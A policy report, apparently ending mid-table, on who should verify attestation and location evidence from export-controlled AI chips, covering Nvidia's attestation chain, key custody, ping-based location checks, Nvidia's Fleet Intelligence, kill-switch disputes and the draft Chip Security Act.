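# Who should verify the evidence from governed AI chips: chipmakers, governments or international bodies

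## What a verifier checks and which keys it needs

AI chips are the processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), on which companies train and run large AI models. Governments increasingly treat them as controlled goods. The United States restricts their export, and researchers have proposed international AI agreements that would depend on knowing where large numbers of chips are and what they do. Enforcing such rules requires evidence, some of which modern chips can produce themselves. A chip can sign a report of its identity and firmware (the low-level software that runs the device), and the time it takes to reply to a message limits how far it can be from the sender. Proposed designs would add signed records of use. Who should decide whether to believe these reports is an open question. The candidates are the company that designed the chip, the government that allowed its export,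 the country where it runs, accredited auditors, an international agency, and rival states checking one another.

Signed evidence is attractive because paper records and site visits leave room for fraud. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server builder Super Micro. Prosecutors allege a conspiracy to smuggle chips to China in which inspectors saw non-working replica servers bearing manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. A cryptographic signature is far harder to forge than a sticker, as long as the key behind it stays secret, so much of the debate about verifiers is about who holds which key.

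### Signatures, certificates and attestation

A digital signature uses two linked numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that the signer shares. To sign a message, the signer's device computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the message changes, and combines it with the private key. Anyone can use the public key to check the resulting signature, which is infeasible to produce without the private key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed this exact message, but not who the holder is or whether the message is true.

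A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given person, company or device. To check it, a verifier needs the issuer's public key, which may come with a certificate from a further issuer. This chain ends at a root key, whose certificate is signed only with that same key, so the verifier has to obtain the root key beforehand by some route it trusts. Whoever holds the root key can vouch for every key below it. Websites use the same system, with certificates issued by organisations called certificate authorities.

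An attestation is a chip's signed statement about its identity and state, which another party can check. The chip reports its state mostly as measurements, each of which is a hash of a piece of firmware or configuration. A verifier can interpret a measurement only if someone supplies the value that approved firmware should produce.

The standard vocabulary for the parties comes from Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind most internet protocols, issued as RFC 9334. It is an informational document, so it describes an architecture and binds no one. Five of its roles matter here:

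- The attester is the device that produces the evidence, in this case the chip.
- The endorser vouches for the device's ability to produce honest evidence, usually by certifying its key. This is typically the manufacturer.
- The reference-value provider publishes the measurements that approved firmware should produce. This too is typically the manufacturer.
- The verifier checks the evidence against the endorsements, the reference values and a policy, and issues a verdict.
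- The relying party acts on the verdict. A licensing office or a treaty partner would be one.

With this division of labour, the relying party only needs to store the verifier's public key and check one signature. It can ignore the details of any particular chip, but it inherits all of the verifier's mistakes and dependencies.

Whether a relying party, such as a licensing office, sees the raw evidence depends on the route the evidence takes. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the chip sends evidence to the verifier, gets a signed verdict back and presents that verdict to the relying party. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the raw evidence and forwards it to a verifier. A licensing office using the background-check model could keep the evidence and ask another verifier for a second opinion, which it couldn't do if it received only the verdict.

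One organisation may hold several roles at once, and in today's AI chips one usually does.

### Checking one Nvidia GPU

Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, built its attestation system for confidential computing, where a customer renting a machine in someone else's data centre wants proof that the operator cannot read the customer's data. Much of the system is closed, but in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed how it works on the H100 GPU by intercepting traffic between Nvidia's software and the hardware.

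During manufacture, each GPU receives a unique device identity key, burned into fuses, and Nvidia issues a certificate for that key. When the GPU starts, a small program in permanent memory begins a sequence in which the chip checks Nvidia's signature on each piece of firmware before running it. The GPU then combines its fused secret with measurements of that firmware to derive a second key pair, the attestation key, so altered firmware would yield a different one. It certifies the attestation key with the device identity key.

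Whoever runs the verifier controls the first step of the check, which is to generate a new random number called a nonce. The GPU must include the nonce in its signed report, so an owner cannot replay an earlier clean report.

The verifier next checks the certificate chain, which has five links: the attestation key, the device identity, an intermediate issuer called the provisioner, the chip model, and Nvidia's root. It discards the root certificate that arrives with the chain and uses its own stored copy, because a compromised driver could have supplied a false one. Valid signatures show that Nvidia vouches for the attestation key as belonging to a genuine GPU.

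An authentic certificate can still be untrustworthy, for instance if someone has stolen its key. The verifier therefore checks the certificates in the chain with Nvidia's online revocation service, where Nvidia decides each certificate's status. According to Nvidia's *API Documentation*, the service returns a signed reply of "good", "revoked" or "unknown", and the sample reply is valid for one day.

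The verifier then reads the signed report, which contains 64 measurement records and a block of data that identifies the versions of the driver and the GPU's start-up firmware. It uses those version numbers to fetch the matching files of reference values. Nvidia generates these files when it builds each release, signs them and hosts them on its own servers. The reference values cover the hardware configuration, the firmware, the state of the chip during start-up and while running, and the driver code that the GPU loads. The verifier compares the measurements with the reference values, record by record.

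Finally, the verifier issues a verdict. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists its contents: whether the nonce matched, whether each certificate is valid, expired or revoked and for what reason, whether the measurements match the reference values, whether debugging functions are switched on, and an overall result of true or false. If the customer uses Nvidia's own Remote Attestation Service as the verifier, Nvidia also signs the verdict.

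The chipmaker supplies the chip's identity, the root of trust, the revocation status and the reference values, and often also decides whether the evidence passes. Another party can choose the nonce and compare the evidence with the reference values.

A pass shows only that a genuine Nvidia GPU holds firmware that Nvidia published. The firmware could still have flaws or back doors, since a hash identifies code without evaluating it. According to *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, the hash is of little use if a state forces a cloud provider to install compromised software, unless it is tied to an audit or to published code, perhaps with a public log to prevent later tampering. Nvidia's list of measured components also includes nothing about the customer's workload, so a regulator cannot learn from the report whether the GPU is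 training a large model or rendering a film.

The adversary in chip governance also differs from the one in confidential computing. Confidential computing protects a customer from the machine's operator, and Gu and colleagues note that its threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe its wiring. In chip governance, the potential adversary owns the hardware and may have years of unsupervised access to it.

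### Replacing the verifier leaves the endorser in place

Having another company check the evidence does not necessarily end dependence on Nvidia. Intel's Trust Authority service verifies Intel's own processors and also returns verdicts on Nvidia GPUs. By default, it forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia, checks the signature on Nvidia's verdict and places that verdict inside its own (Intel, 2026). When Nvidia's service is unavailable, Intel issues no verdict.

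Intel can instead run the GPU comparison locally. That removes the live call to Nvidia's verifier, but the local version still takes its reference values and revocation status from Nvidia. An Intel verdict produced this way means that Intel correctly compared the GPU's measurements with values Nvidia provided. This would catch an Nvidia verifier that passed chips whose measurements did not match, but not false reference values, a certificate for a chip that does not exist, or a failure to revoke a stolen key.

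The same holds for customers who want everything on their own premises. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a product for sites with no outside connection or with strict rules on where data may go. It stores copies of Nvidia's reference and revocation data, and access requires an agreement with Nvidia. Nvidia's terms also require a commercial licence for anyone offering its attestation software as part of a paid service, which would presumably include a private auditor.

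The architecture itself does not require any of this. Birkholz and colleagues allow a verifier to store the public keys of individual devices and trust them directly, or an owner to run a separate endorser for its own devices. An inspectorate that recorded each chip's public key as it left the factory could keep its own register and revocation list. To be independent on reference values as well, it would need enough access to Nvidia's code to work out for itself what measurements approved firmware should produce, and most of that code is closed. When enrolling a chip, the inspectorate would still have to ask the manufacturer whether it is genuine or physically examine it.

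### The keys, one by one

Attestation reports a chip's state but does not stop the chip from running. Some proposals add an operating licence, a signed, expiring permission without which the chip stops or slows down. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which a meter on the chip counts some measure of work, such as clock cycles. The licence states how much work the chip may do, identifies the chip by its device number and carries a serial number so that the owner cannot use it twice. The chip checks the licence's signature against the provider's public key, stored in memory that no one can alter. When the allowance runs out, the chip throttles itself until a new licence arrives. Intel already sells licences that unlock functions on some of its processors, but research on licences for AI governance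 is at an early stage.

With licences included, the system depends on five kinds of key. Their holders have very different powers.

| Key | Who holds it | What the holder could do by abuse | What theft or loss would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device identity | The chip; also the factory, if it made the key outside the chip and kept a copy | Sign false reports in that chip's name, including from another machine | Theft compromises one chip at a time, unless a factory store leaks |
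| Root | The chipmaker | Certify keys that belong to no genuine chip | Theft puts every certificate in doubt and forces every verifier to install a new root; loss blocks new branches of the chain but leaves existing chips checkable |
| Firmware signing | The chipmaker | Make chips accept firmware that removes a limit or falsifies a usage record | A thief could do the same; loss ends security updates |
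| Operating licence | Undecided; proposals speak of a "license provider" | Shut down a lawful user by refusing renewal, or exempt a favoured one | A thief could license any chip; after a loss, every chip runs down as its licence expires |
| Verdict signing | The verifier | Pass a bad chip or fail a good one | A thief could issue passes without touching a chip; relying parties recover by switching to a new key |

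The rows do not show how these powers combine. A thief who steals only the firmware-signing key can get a chip to run doctored firmware, but an earlier stage of start-up will already have measured that firmware, and the measurement will not match any published reference value. A chipmaker that both signs firmware and publishes reference values could publish a value that matches, and a government that can give the chipmaker secret orders could make it do so. Splitting those two jobs between different organisations would improve security more than adding a second verifier.

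The chip stores the licence provider's public key in memory that cannot be changed. This prevents a counterfeiter from swapping the key, but it also prevents the provider from replacing it if the matching private key is stolen. A designer would have to build in spare keys from the start, or require several holders to sign each licence so that a thief could not forge one with a single stolen key.

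Failing a good chip is also a serious abuse. The Trusted Computing Group points out that large AI clusters have almost no slack, so one wrong attestation signal can cause hardware worth millions to be rejected. A verifier that can fail chips therefore has economic leverage over their owner, even without a licence mechanism.

The device identity key is the most exposed because it sits in the inspected party's building. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that adversaries with physical access can potentially extract such keys from a chip, so someone must be able to revoke them. In the sample verdict that Intel publishes, the GPU's certificate chain doesn't expire until 31 December 9999, so revocation is the only practical way to withdraw trust from a chip, and Nvidia currently decides whether to do that.

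### Locating a chip by timing its replies

Attestation does not show where a chip is. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that Nvidia's mechanism requires trust in the vendor's key hierarchy and still does not establish a machine's physical location. Satellite positioning is a poor way to locate chips. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that an attacker can fake the signals and that they often fail to penetrate data-centre walls.

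The leading proposal is ping-based location verification, which bounds a chip's distance from a known server by timing its signed reply. A landmark server at a known place sends the chip a fresh challenge. The chip signs it with its private key and sends it back, and the server notes the time that has passed. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km per second, the figure that the IETF (2026) uses in a draft on location in attestation results, or 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to travel out and back, so

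distance ≤ 200 km/ms × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2.

A 10 ms round trip means the chip is within 1,000 km of the server, even if signing took no time. A chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly cannot be in mainland China, which is nearly 2,000 km away. At 20 ms the limit grows to 2,000 km, so the chip could be in mainland China. Measuring from several landmarks gives several circles, and the chip must lie where they overlap.

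An owner can always delay a reply to make the chip look farther away. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if the timing cannot rule out a forbidden place, regulators should treat the chip as though it might be there. Replies that arrive too fast are the greater danger. Because ordinary internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues, some systems estimate distance from typical delays instead of the physical limit. This gives a tighter estimate for honest users, but a smuggler with a private fibre line can beat the typical delay and make the chip appear closer than it is. The physical limit is harder to cheat, though a radio or satellite link carries signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond and would widen the 10 ms circle to about 1,500 km.

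This location check fails if the owner can copy the chip's private key, because a machine near the landmark could then reply in the chip's place while the chip works on another continent. The method also can't locate chips in crates or warehouses, since an unpowered chip cannot reply.

Cost is a minor obstacle. Drawing on *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the landmark network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run, plus a one-off firmware cost of less than $1 million.

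Deciding who runs the servers is harder. Whoever controls a landmark's clock can make a chip appear to be somewhere else, so the network's operator is in effect a second verifier. Avellar and Grunewald assign the network to the chipmakers, and Nvidia has announced that it will require some overseas cloud companies to use its own location-checking software, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). In *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), a report from Georgetown University's CSET research centre, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen judge ping-based checks backed by physical inspections to be the most robust feasible method. To avoid conflicts of interest, they recommend that a third party certified by the US export-control bureau, rather than the chipmakers, run the servers.

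### Four tests and four settings

Four tests separate the candidates for verifier:

- **Trust** is whether the relying party has good reason to expect an honest verdict, above all when honesty would cost the verifier money or advantage.
- **Technical capacity** covers the skill and staff to protect keys, run servers, recognise forged evidence and keep up with each new generation of chips.
- **Legitimacy** is the recognised authority to demand evidence and act on it, together with some way for the inspected party to appeal.
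- **Acceptability to the inspected party** depends largely on what the verifier learns and could do with it. Evidence can reveal weak firmware to an attacker, and Nvidia's attestation service collects the internet address and unique identity of each GPU it checks.

The weight of each test changes with the setting:

- In **export control**, a government wants to know whether chips it let out of the country have stayed where the licence allows. The buyer's consent matters least here, because the exporter can make checks a condition of sale.
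- In **domestic oversight**, a state checks companies on its own territory. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the compute rules of the European Union and the United States, the latter since revoked, relied on figures that companies reported themselves, with no independent technical check.
- In **deals with importing partners**, a friendly or neutral country accepts checks in return for access to chips. It will want assurance that the checks cannot become a means of spying on its industry or of switching it off.
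- In **agreements between rivals**, each side expects the other to cheat if it can, and neither will take the word of a chipmaker under the other's jurisdiction. Ansari finds that the mechanisms such treaties need most, among them on-chip metering of computation, are also the least mature.

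## The case for the chipmaker

Nvidia already does most of a verifier's work, so a government that chose it as the verifier would have little to build. Any other verifier would have to start by asking Nvidia for data, code or access.

The chipmaker's knowledge of the hardware matters most when someone finds a flaw that lets owners falsify measurements. Someone then has to work out which chips have the flaw, write and sign new firmware, publish new reference values and get verifiers to reject the old ones. One company can do all of this in a single release. If several organisations share the work, each has to wait for the one before, and owners can use the flaw in the meantime. An outside verifier would need the chipmaker for the fix anyway, since only the chipmaker can sign firmware.

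Commercial demand also funds part of the system. Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that cloud customers want proof that software is running unaltered, which is close to what an inspector wants, so companies have a financial reason to fix weaknesses. They have less reason to guard against physical attacks by the chip's owner.

Chipmakers can also use contracts to attach conditions to a sale anywhere, whereas a regulator needs a law and its authority usually ends at the border. Nvidia did this several times in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region must join Nvidia's tracking system to become official partners. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, Nvidia also reportedly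 told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. Buyers seem willing to accept such conditions. A sales executive at a US server company with a Malaysian hub told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that the firm would gladly install the tracking software if it helped customers get approved for GPUs, though he worried about delays for honest buyers.

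This leverage weakens further down the supply chain. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate hearing in December 2026 that Nvidia sells chips to computer manufacturers, which build them into systems for data centres (Deccan Chronicle, *Computers Being Smuggled With Our Chips*, 2026). A smuggler who buys through two or three intermediaries may never sign anything with Nvidia.

### The 2024 proposal for renewable licences

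*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed a much stronger role for whoever issues a chip's operating licence. Every high-performance data-centre AI chip would have a hardened security module, which would check that the chip had valid, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current licence. If either check failed, the module would block the chip from running. The manufacturer or a regulator would periodically renew the licence, a key similar to those that unlock commercial software.

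CNAS found that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had many of the necessary features, but that their makers had not designed them to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. The proposal therefore came in stages. Exporters could start with a firmware update that put an early form of licence on chips bound for places with a high smuggling risk. Later chips would show permanent marks if anyone tampered with them, so occasional inspections could detect it. Eventually, chips would resist tampering well enough to make inspections less necessary. CNAS estimated that leading firms could build adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years, or between mid-2025 and early 2028, counting from January 2024.

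Nvidia has since built much of the reporting side of this but refused to build anything that would disable a chip remotely. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, is the main advocate of licences in Congress. In May 2025 he told Reuters he planned a bill to stop unlicensed chips from booting. In November 2026 he was still planning one, now for the new year, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

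### What Nvidia's fleet software does

Nvidia's tracking system, Fleet Intelligence, is free and is mainly meant to help data centres keep their GPUs working properly. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server that holds GPUs. Nvidia says the agent collects data on the server, its GPUs, the links between them and the network, and streams the data to Nvidia's cloud service. The data include power use, temperature, hardware errors and how busy each GPU is. The customer sees the results on a dashboard, grouped by site.

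The agent has read-only access, so it cannot change a server's settings. Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can check what it collects. Customers can also save a sample of its output to their own disk and inspect it.

The agent also runs Nvidia's attestation check on the GPUs every day or on request. Fleet Intelligence monitors three generations of data-centre GPU (Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin) but attests only the last two. Hopper includes the H100 and the H200. President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow Nvidia to export the H200 to China.

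An Nvidia official told Reuters in December 2025, in a report carried by The Standard, that the location software would time a chip's communications with Nvidia's servers and locate the chip about as well as other internet services can. Reuters' sources said that this could indicate which country a chip was in. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that the service combines these timings with other readings from the server.

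It is hard to say how well this would work against someone trying to cheat, because Nvidia's technical description covers attestation in some detail but doesn't explain how the service calculates location. It leaves open whether the estimate rests on the physical limit on signal speed or on typical delays, which are easier to beat, and whether the GPU itself signs the timed reply.

Fleet Intelligence began as an optional tool and remains optional for most customers. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (newer, smaller cloud companies that buy GPUs and rent them out) outside the United States to use the software. The announced requirement does not cover American cloud companies or firms that run GPUs for their own use. Nvidia said the system covered over 100,000 data-centre GPUs. By comparison, Nvidia runs hundreds of thousands in its own cloud service.

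Nvidia describes the software as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control bureau. Nvidia is therefore the verifier and BIS the relying party, but the customer being inspected installs the agent and can switch it off. If a GPU were stolen, Nvidia would see only that it had stopped reporting, which could also be due to a power cut or a software fault. A chip that stopped reporting would eventually stop working under the CNAS design, but a GPU that drops out of Fleet Intelligence keeps working, and someone has to go and look for it. Nvidia says it will keep visiting customers' sites for this reason. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee that the software helps to detect and prevent smuggling, but that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

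### Kill switches and the argument over feasibility

Nvidia set out its opposition to remote disabling in August 2025, days after China's internet regulator had begun questioning it about back doors. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips*, the company argued that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them too. It compared a hardwired kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. As a precedent, it cited the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device that the US government designed to let it decipher users' calls. Nvidia did not object to optional software that the user controls, such as a phone finder.

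Much of this argument concerns secret mechanisms. An operating licence need not be secret, since the buyer could know its terms before paying. The security worry still applies to licences, because thieves have stolen hardware vendors' signing keys before. Nvidia already faces a comparable risk, since anyone who holds its firmware-signing key could sign an update that disables a GPU. The strongest part of Nvidia's case is the owner's loss of control, because an owner can decline a firmware update but can't stop a licence from expiring. The contrast with optional software has weakened since November 2026, because some neoclouds must now run Fleet Intelligence to get chips.

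The industry has also questioned whether tracking is possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on advanced AI chips. It called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they "never put anything in writing", according to a summary by Newsroom America. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

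Foster has an interest in the outcome, and nobody else has confirmed the conversations. But by November Nvidia had already released software that estimates where GPUs are, which fits his account better than the association's. The CAIS Action Fund, a group campaigning for the bill, also quotes Nvidia calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop" and says prototypes already run on H100s. In the association's defence, it speaks for many companies besides Nvidia, and locating a cooperative customer's GPU is much easier than locating one whose owner is trying to hide it, which nobody has shown can be done at scale.

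If Foster is right, the episode counts against letting the chipmaker verify the evidence. Congress needed to know what the chips could do, but the company that knew best had a commercial interest in the answer, and its private statements differed from its trade association's public ones.

### Would a chipmaker report its own customers?

A verifier's most useful findings are the unwelcome ones, and a chipmaker's would be about its own customers. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence" that anyone was smuggling the company's AI chips to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang told senators in December 2026 that he believed it was happening.

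The hearing focused on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that US authorities are investigating for smuggling GPUs into China. Nvidia reportedly sold it billions of dollars' worth of chips. Huang testified that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. That may well be true, but an honest seller can still fail to look very hard, especially at a large customer. Volkswagen and Boeing are the best-known cases of regulators relying on a manufacturer's own evidence.

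One reply is that Nvidia currently loses little by being honest. Demand for its GPUs still exceeds supply, so if it refuses to sell a chip to a suspicious buyer, it can sell that chip to someone else, while a smuggling scandal could shut it out of whole export markets. This argument holds only while the shortage lasts. CNAS suggested a more durable incentive, in which the government would promise chipmakers access to certain export markets if they built in specified security features. But such a promise would reward a company for building the features, and might discourage it from reporting that they had failed.

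Nvidia also set up a board committee on national security and export controls in November 2026, and it is hiring a chief compliance officer. But it dropped a plan to route that officer's reports through a committee, and the officer will instead report to Huang and the board, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Huang, raising governance concerns* (2026). A governance adviser quoted in the article called dual reporting normal and said what matters is who can hire and fire the officer and set their pay.

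Outside checks would do more to answer the objection. The open-source agent lets anyone see what data leave a server, but Nvidia runs the code that estimates location, and Nvidia decides how to respond to an alert. An auditor would need the raw evidence, the verdicts and a record of how staff handled each failure. The auditor could also test the system by moving a few enrolled GPUs somewhere they should not be and seeing whether Nvidia reported them.

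### Pressure from Washington

Huang said in a written statement that the US government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is to comply fully. The company is also creating a national-security team, staffed partly by former government employees, to work with the intelligence community. This closeness is mostly an advantage for US export control, because the US government relies on the evidence. A foreign buyer has more cause for concern, because a government with influence over who runs Nvidia might also influence its verdicts. Huang resigned in November 2026, and experts quoted by BNN Bloomberg criticised the board for reinstating him under pressure from President Trump.

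Nvidia's refusal to build kill switches partly answers the objection, since Washington cannot order it to use a switch that does not exist. The open agent also helps, because a foreign customer can confirm that it sends only machine data. But machine data can be sensitive too. A rival government could learn a good deal about a national AI project from a record of how busy each GPU is. Publishing the agent's code also reveals nothing about the firmware or the chip beneath it. Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem with using today's secure chips for AI governance. For real assurance, an importing country would need its own experts to examine Nvidia's closed firmware, and probably some of the chips.

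### Rival chipmakers and dependent customers

Each chipmaker would verify only its own products. Intel, AMD and Nvidia have separate attestation systems, each with its own root key, and a single AI server often combines one company's processors with another's GPUs. A regulator would have to deal with several verifiers of varying quality, and smugglers would favour the chips with the weakest checks.

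Incompatible formats are the easier problem to fix. Intel's service already includes an Nvidia verdict in its own, and CNAS recommended that the US standards institute, NIST, write common technical standards and reference designs. A regulator could require a single format for verdicts and a minimum level of security for every chip it licenses. But it would still have to test each company's system itself, which takes much of the expertise that it was supposed to be able to do without by relying on chipmakers.

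Verification could also add to Nvidia's power over its customers. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that Nvidia requires neoclouds to hand over lists of their customers and each one's capacity needs before it allocates chips, and that it can take chips back if a data centre runs late. Nvidia declined to comment. Data from Fleet Intelligence would show Nvidia how heavily those neoclouds use their GPUs, and Nvidia has a cloud business of its own. A cloud company in a dispute with Nvidia might reasonably fear an unfavourable verdict, and it would have nobody else to appeal to.

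The remedy is to collect less data and keep verification separate from the company's other work. A location check needs a signed reply and a time, but not temperatures or customer lists. Nvidia could run it separately from the health monitoring, bar its sales staff from seeing the results and let an outside body hear appeals. Auditors could check for favouritism by comparing how the company treated similar failures at different customers.

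### When the maker runs the chips

Some of the largest chip designers are their own biggest customers. Google and Amazon, for example, design AI chips for their own data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* reports that, according to two sources who spoke to Reuters, Google's parent, Alphabet, tracks the location of its Tensor chips across all its data centres to guard against theft. This suggests that location tracking is practical and that a company can have its own reasons to want it. But if Google were also the official verifier, the company under inspection would be both endorser and verifier of its own chips. A regulator would have little more than the company's word, which existing compute-reporting rules already provide.

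The same problem arises between states with Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. The United States would not accept Huawei's verification of chips in Chinese data centres, just as China would not accept Nvidia's for chips in American ones.

An outside audit is again a possible answer, but in this case the auditor would need its own register of chip keys and its own reference values. The auditor would then be the verifier, even though Google or Huawei would still make the chips and sign the firmware.

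## The case for the exporting government

When a GPU drops out of Nvidia's tracking system, Nvidia can ask the customer what happened and visit the site if the customer agrees. Nvidia can't search a warehouse, demand a distributor's bank records or prosecute anyone. A government can do all three on its own territory, which is the simplest argument for making the exporting government the verifier.

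If the US Commerce Department checks the evidence itself, it does not have to rely on another verifier's honesty, which removes most of the trust problem in export control. The government also has more to lose from a missed case than the chipmaker does. If a smuggler diverts a shipment to a Chinese military laboratory, the chipmaker has already been paid and suffers only if the diversion becomes public, but the United States loses the advantage that the control was meant to protect, whether or not anyone finds out.

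### Powers that a company lacks

Commerce's authority comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which BIS administers. The law covers exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country, so US jurisdiction continues after a chip's first sale. It also covers many chips made abroad with American technology, which matters because the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of Nvidia's GPUs. When a sale needs an export licence (permission to ship the chip, not an operating licence to run it), Commerce can refuse the licence or attach conditions, such as requiring reports on where the chips are.

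Investigators can issue subpoenas, and a court can jail a wilful violator for up to 20 years. Commerce can also fine companies and cut them off from US exports, which few neoclouds would survive. The chipmaker must answer to the same investigators. According to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026), Nvidia has received subpoenas as a witness in criminal cases about possible smuggling to China.

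The Super Micro case shows why these powers matter. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* recounts that the defendants allegedly used hair dryers to move labels from the real servers to dummies. A location check would have caught the dummy servers, since a dummy can't sign a reply, but it would not have revealed where the real ones went or who paid for them. Investigators need shipping records, bank transfers and witnesses to find that out.

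A government can use intelligence to interpret ambiguous evidence from chips. If 200 GPUs in a Malaysian data centre stop replying on the same night, an intercepted message about a truck would point to theft. A government will rarely share an intercept with a chipmaker or a private auditor, so only the state and people it has cleared can combine the two kinds of evidence.

These powers are weaker outside US territory. American officials generally need the host state's agreement to inspect a data centre, and a subpoena is hard to enforce against a company with no people, property or business in the United States.

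### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would specifically require the Commerce Department to have exported AI chips tracked. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026, and Huizenga offered a further revision in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The provisions below come from the June text (Huizenga 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*), which negotiators may have changed since.

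The Act covers AI chips designed or marketed for data centres, and the computers that contain them. It applies only once they leave the United States, so it would do nothing for domestic oversight.

**Which mechanisms count.** Every covered product would need a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted it to a "destination of concern". These destinations are the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, and any others that the Secretary of Commerce names. The text lists four ways to comply:

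- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the chips are supposed to be
- periodic statements by a company that all its chips are accounted for
- ping-based location verification through a "trusted landmark server"
- any other mechanism, or combination, that the Secretary finds can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

The company statements, which the bill calls "attestations", are written assurances from people and are unrelated to a chip's signed report. An American company or its subsidiary can make them if it certifies that it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. The Secretary can also accept statements from other companies that the department judges reliable. A large American cloud provider could therefore face no technical check.

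Commerce chooses the requirements and can set different ones for different regions and companies. Under the March text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), Commerce would have had to require the mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable". Under the June text, it would have to require them only as far as they fit the recommendations that its Secretary will have sent to Congress, so the department would largely set the extent of its own obligation.

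The June text leaves open who must report a missing chip, and whether anyone must. The March text required the final rule to include a duty to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, or when there was evidence of tampering. The June text changed "includes" to "may include", which makes the duty optional. If Commerce creates the duty, it must ask for public comments and then decide who bears it, which could be the chipmaker, the exporter or the data centre. Without the duty, a company that knew its chips had stopped responding could tell no one without breaking any rule under this Act.

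The Commerce Department *may* verify the location and ownership of exported chips in whatever way it thinks appropriate, and it *may* keep a record of where each chip is and who uses it. For that record, it can demand information from almost anyone who handles the chips, from the designer to the firm that provides physical security. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), which estimates the cost of the March version, notes that even companies that need no export licence could be required to supply information.

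Commerce would have 210 days from enactment to tell Congress which mechanisms it plans to require, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to issue the final rule. If the president signed the bill in late December 2026, the requirement would take effect by late December 2027. A review of stronger mechanisms, including protection against tampering, would be due a year after that. Commerce could then take up to two more years to require them, or decide not to. The original bill allowed 180 days for the first requirement, according to Rehman.

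Nothing in the Act "may be construed to direct" Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing". (Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area.) The same clause covers location mechanisms that need physical changes to hardware. This is weaker than a ban, because the clause does not remove any power that Commerce has under other laws, and the Act separately preserves the department's existing enforcement authority. Operating licences of the kind Foster wants would need a different legal basis.

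The Secretary can waive any of the requirements after finding, among other things, that they unduly burden American competitiveness. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification, but the text gives it no power to block the waiver.

The work would divide roughly as follows.

| Task | Who does it under the June 2026 text |
|---|---|
| Choose the acceptable mechanisms | Commerce |
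| Build and install them | Chip designers and exporters |
| Run the landmark servers | Nobody named |
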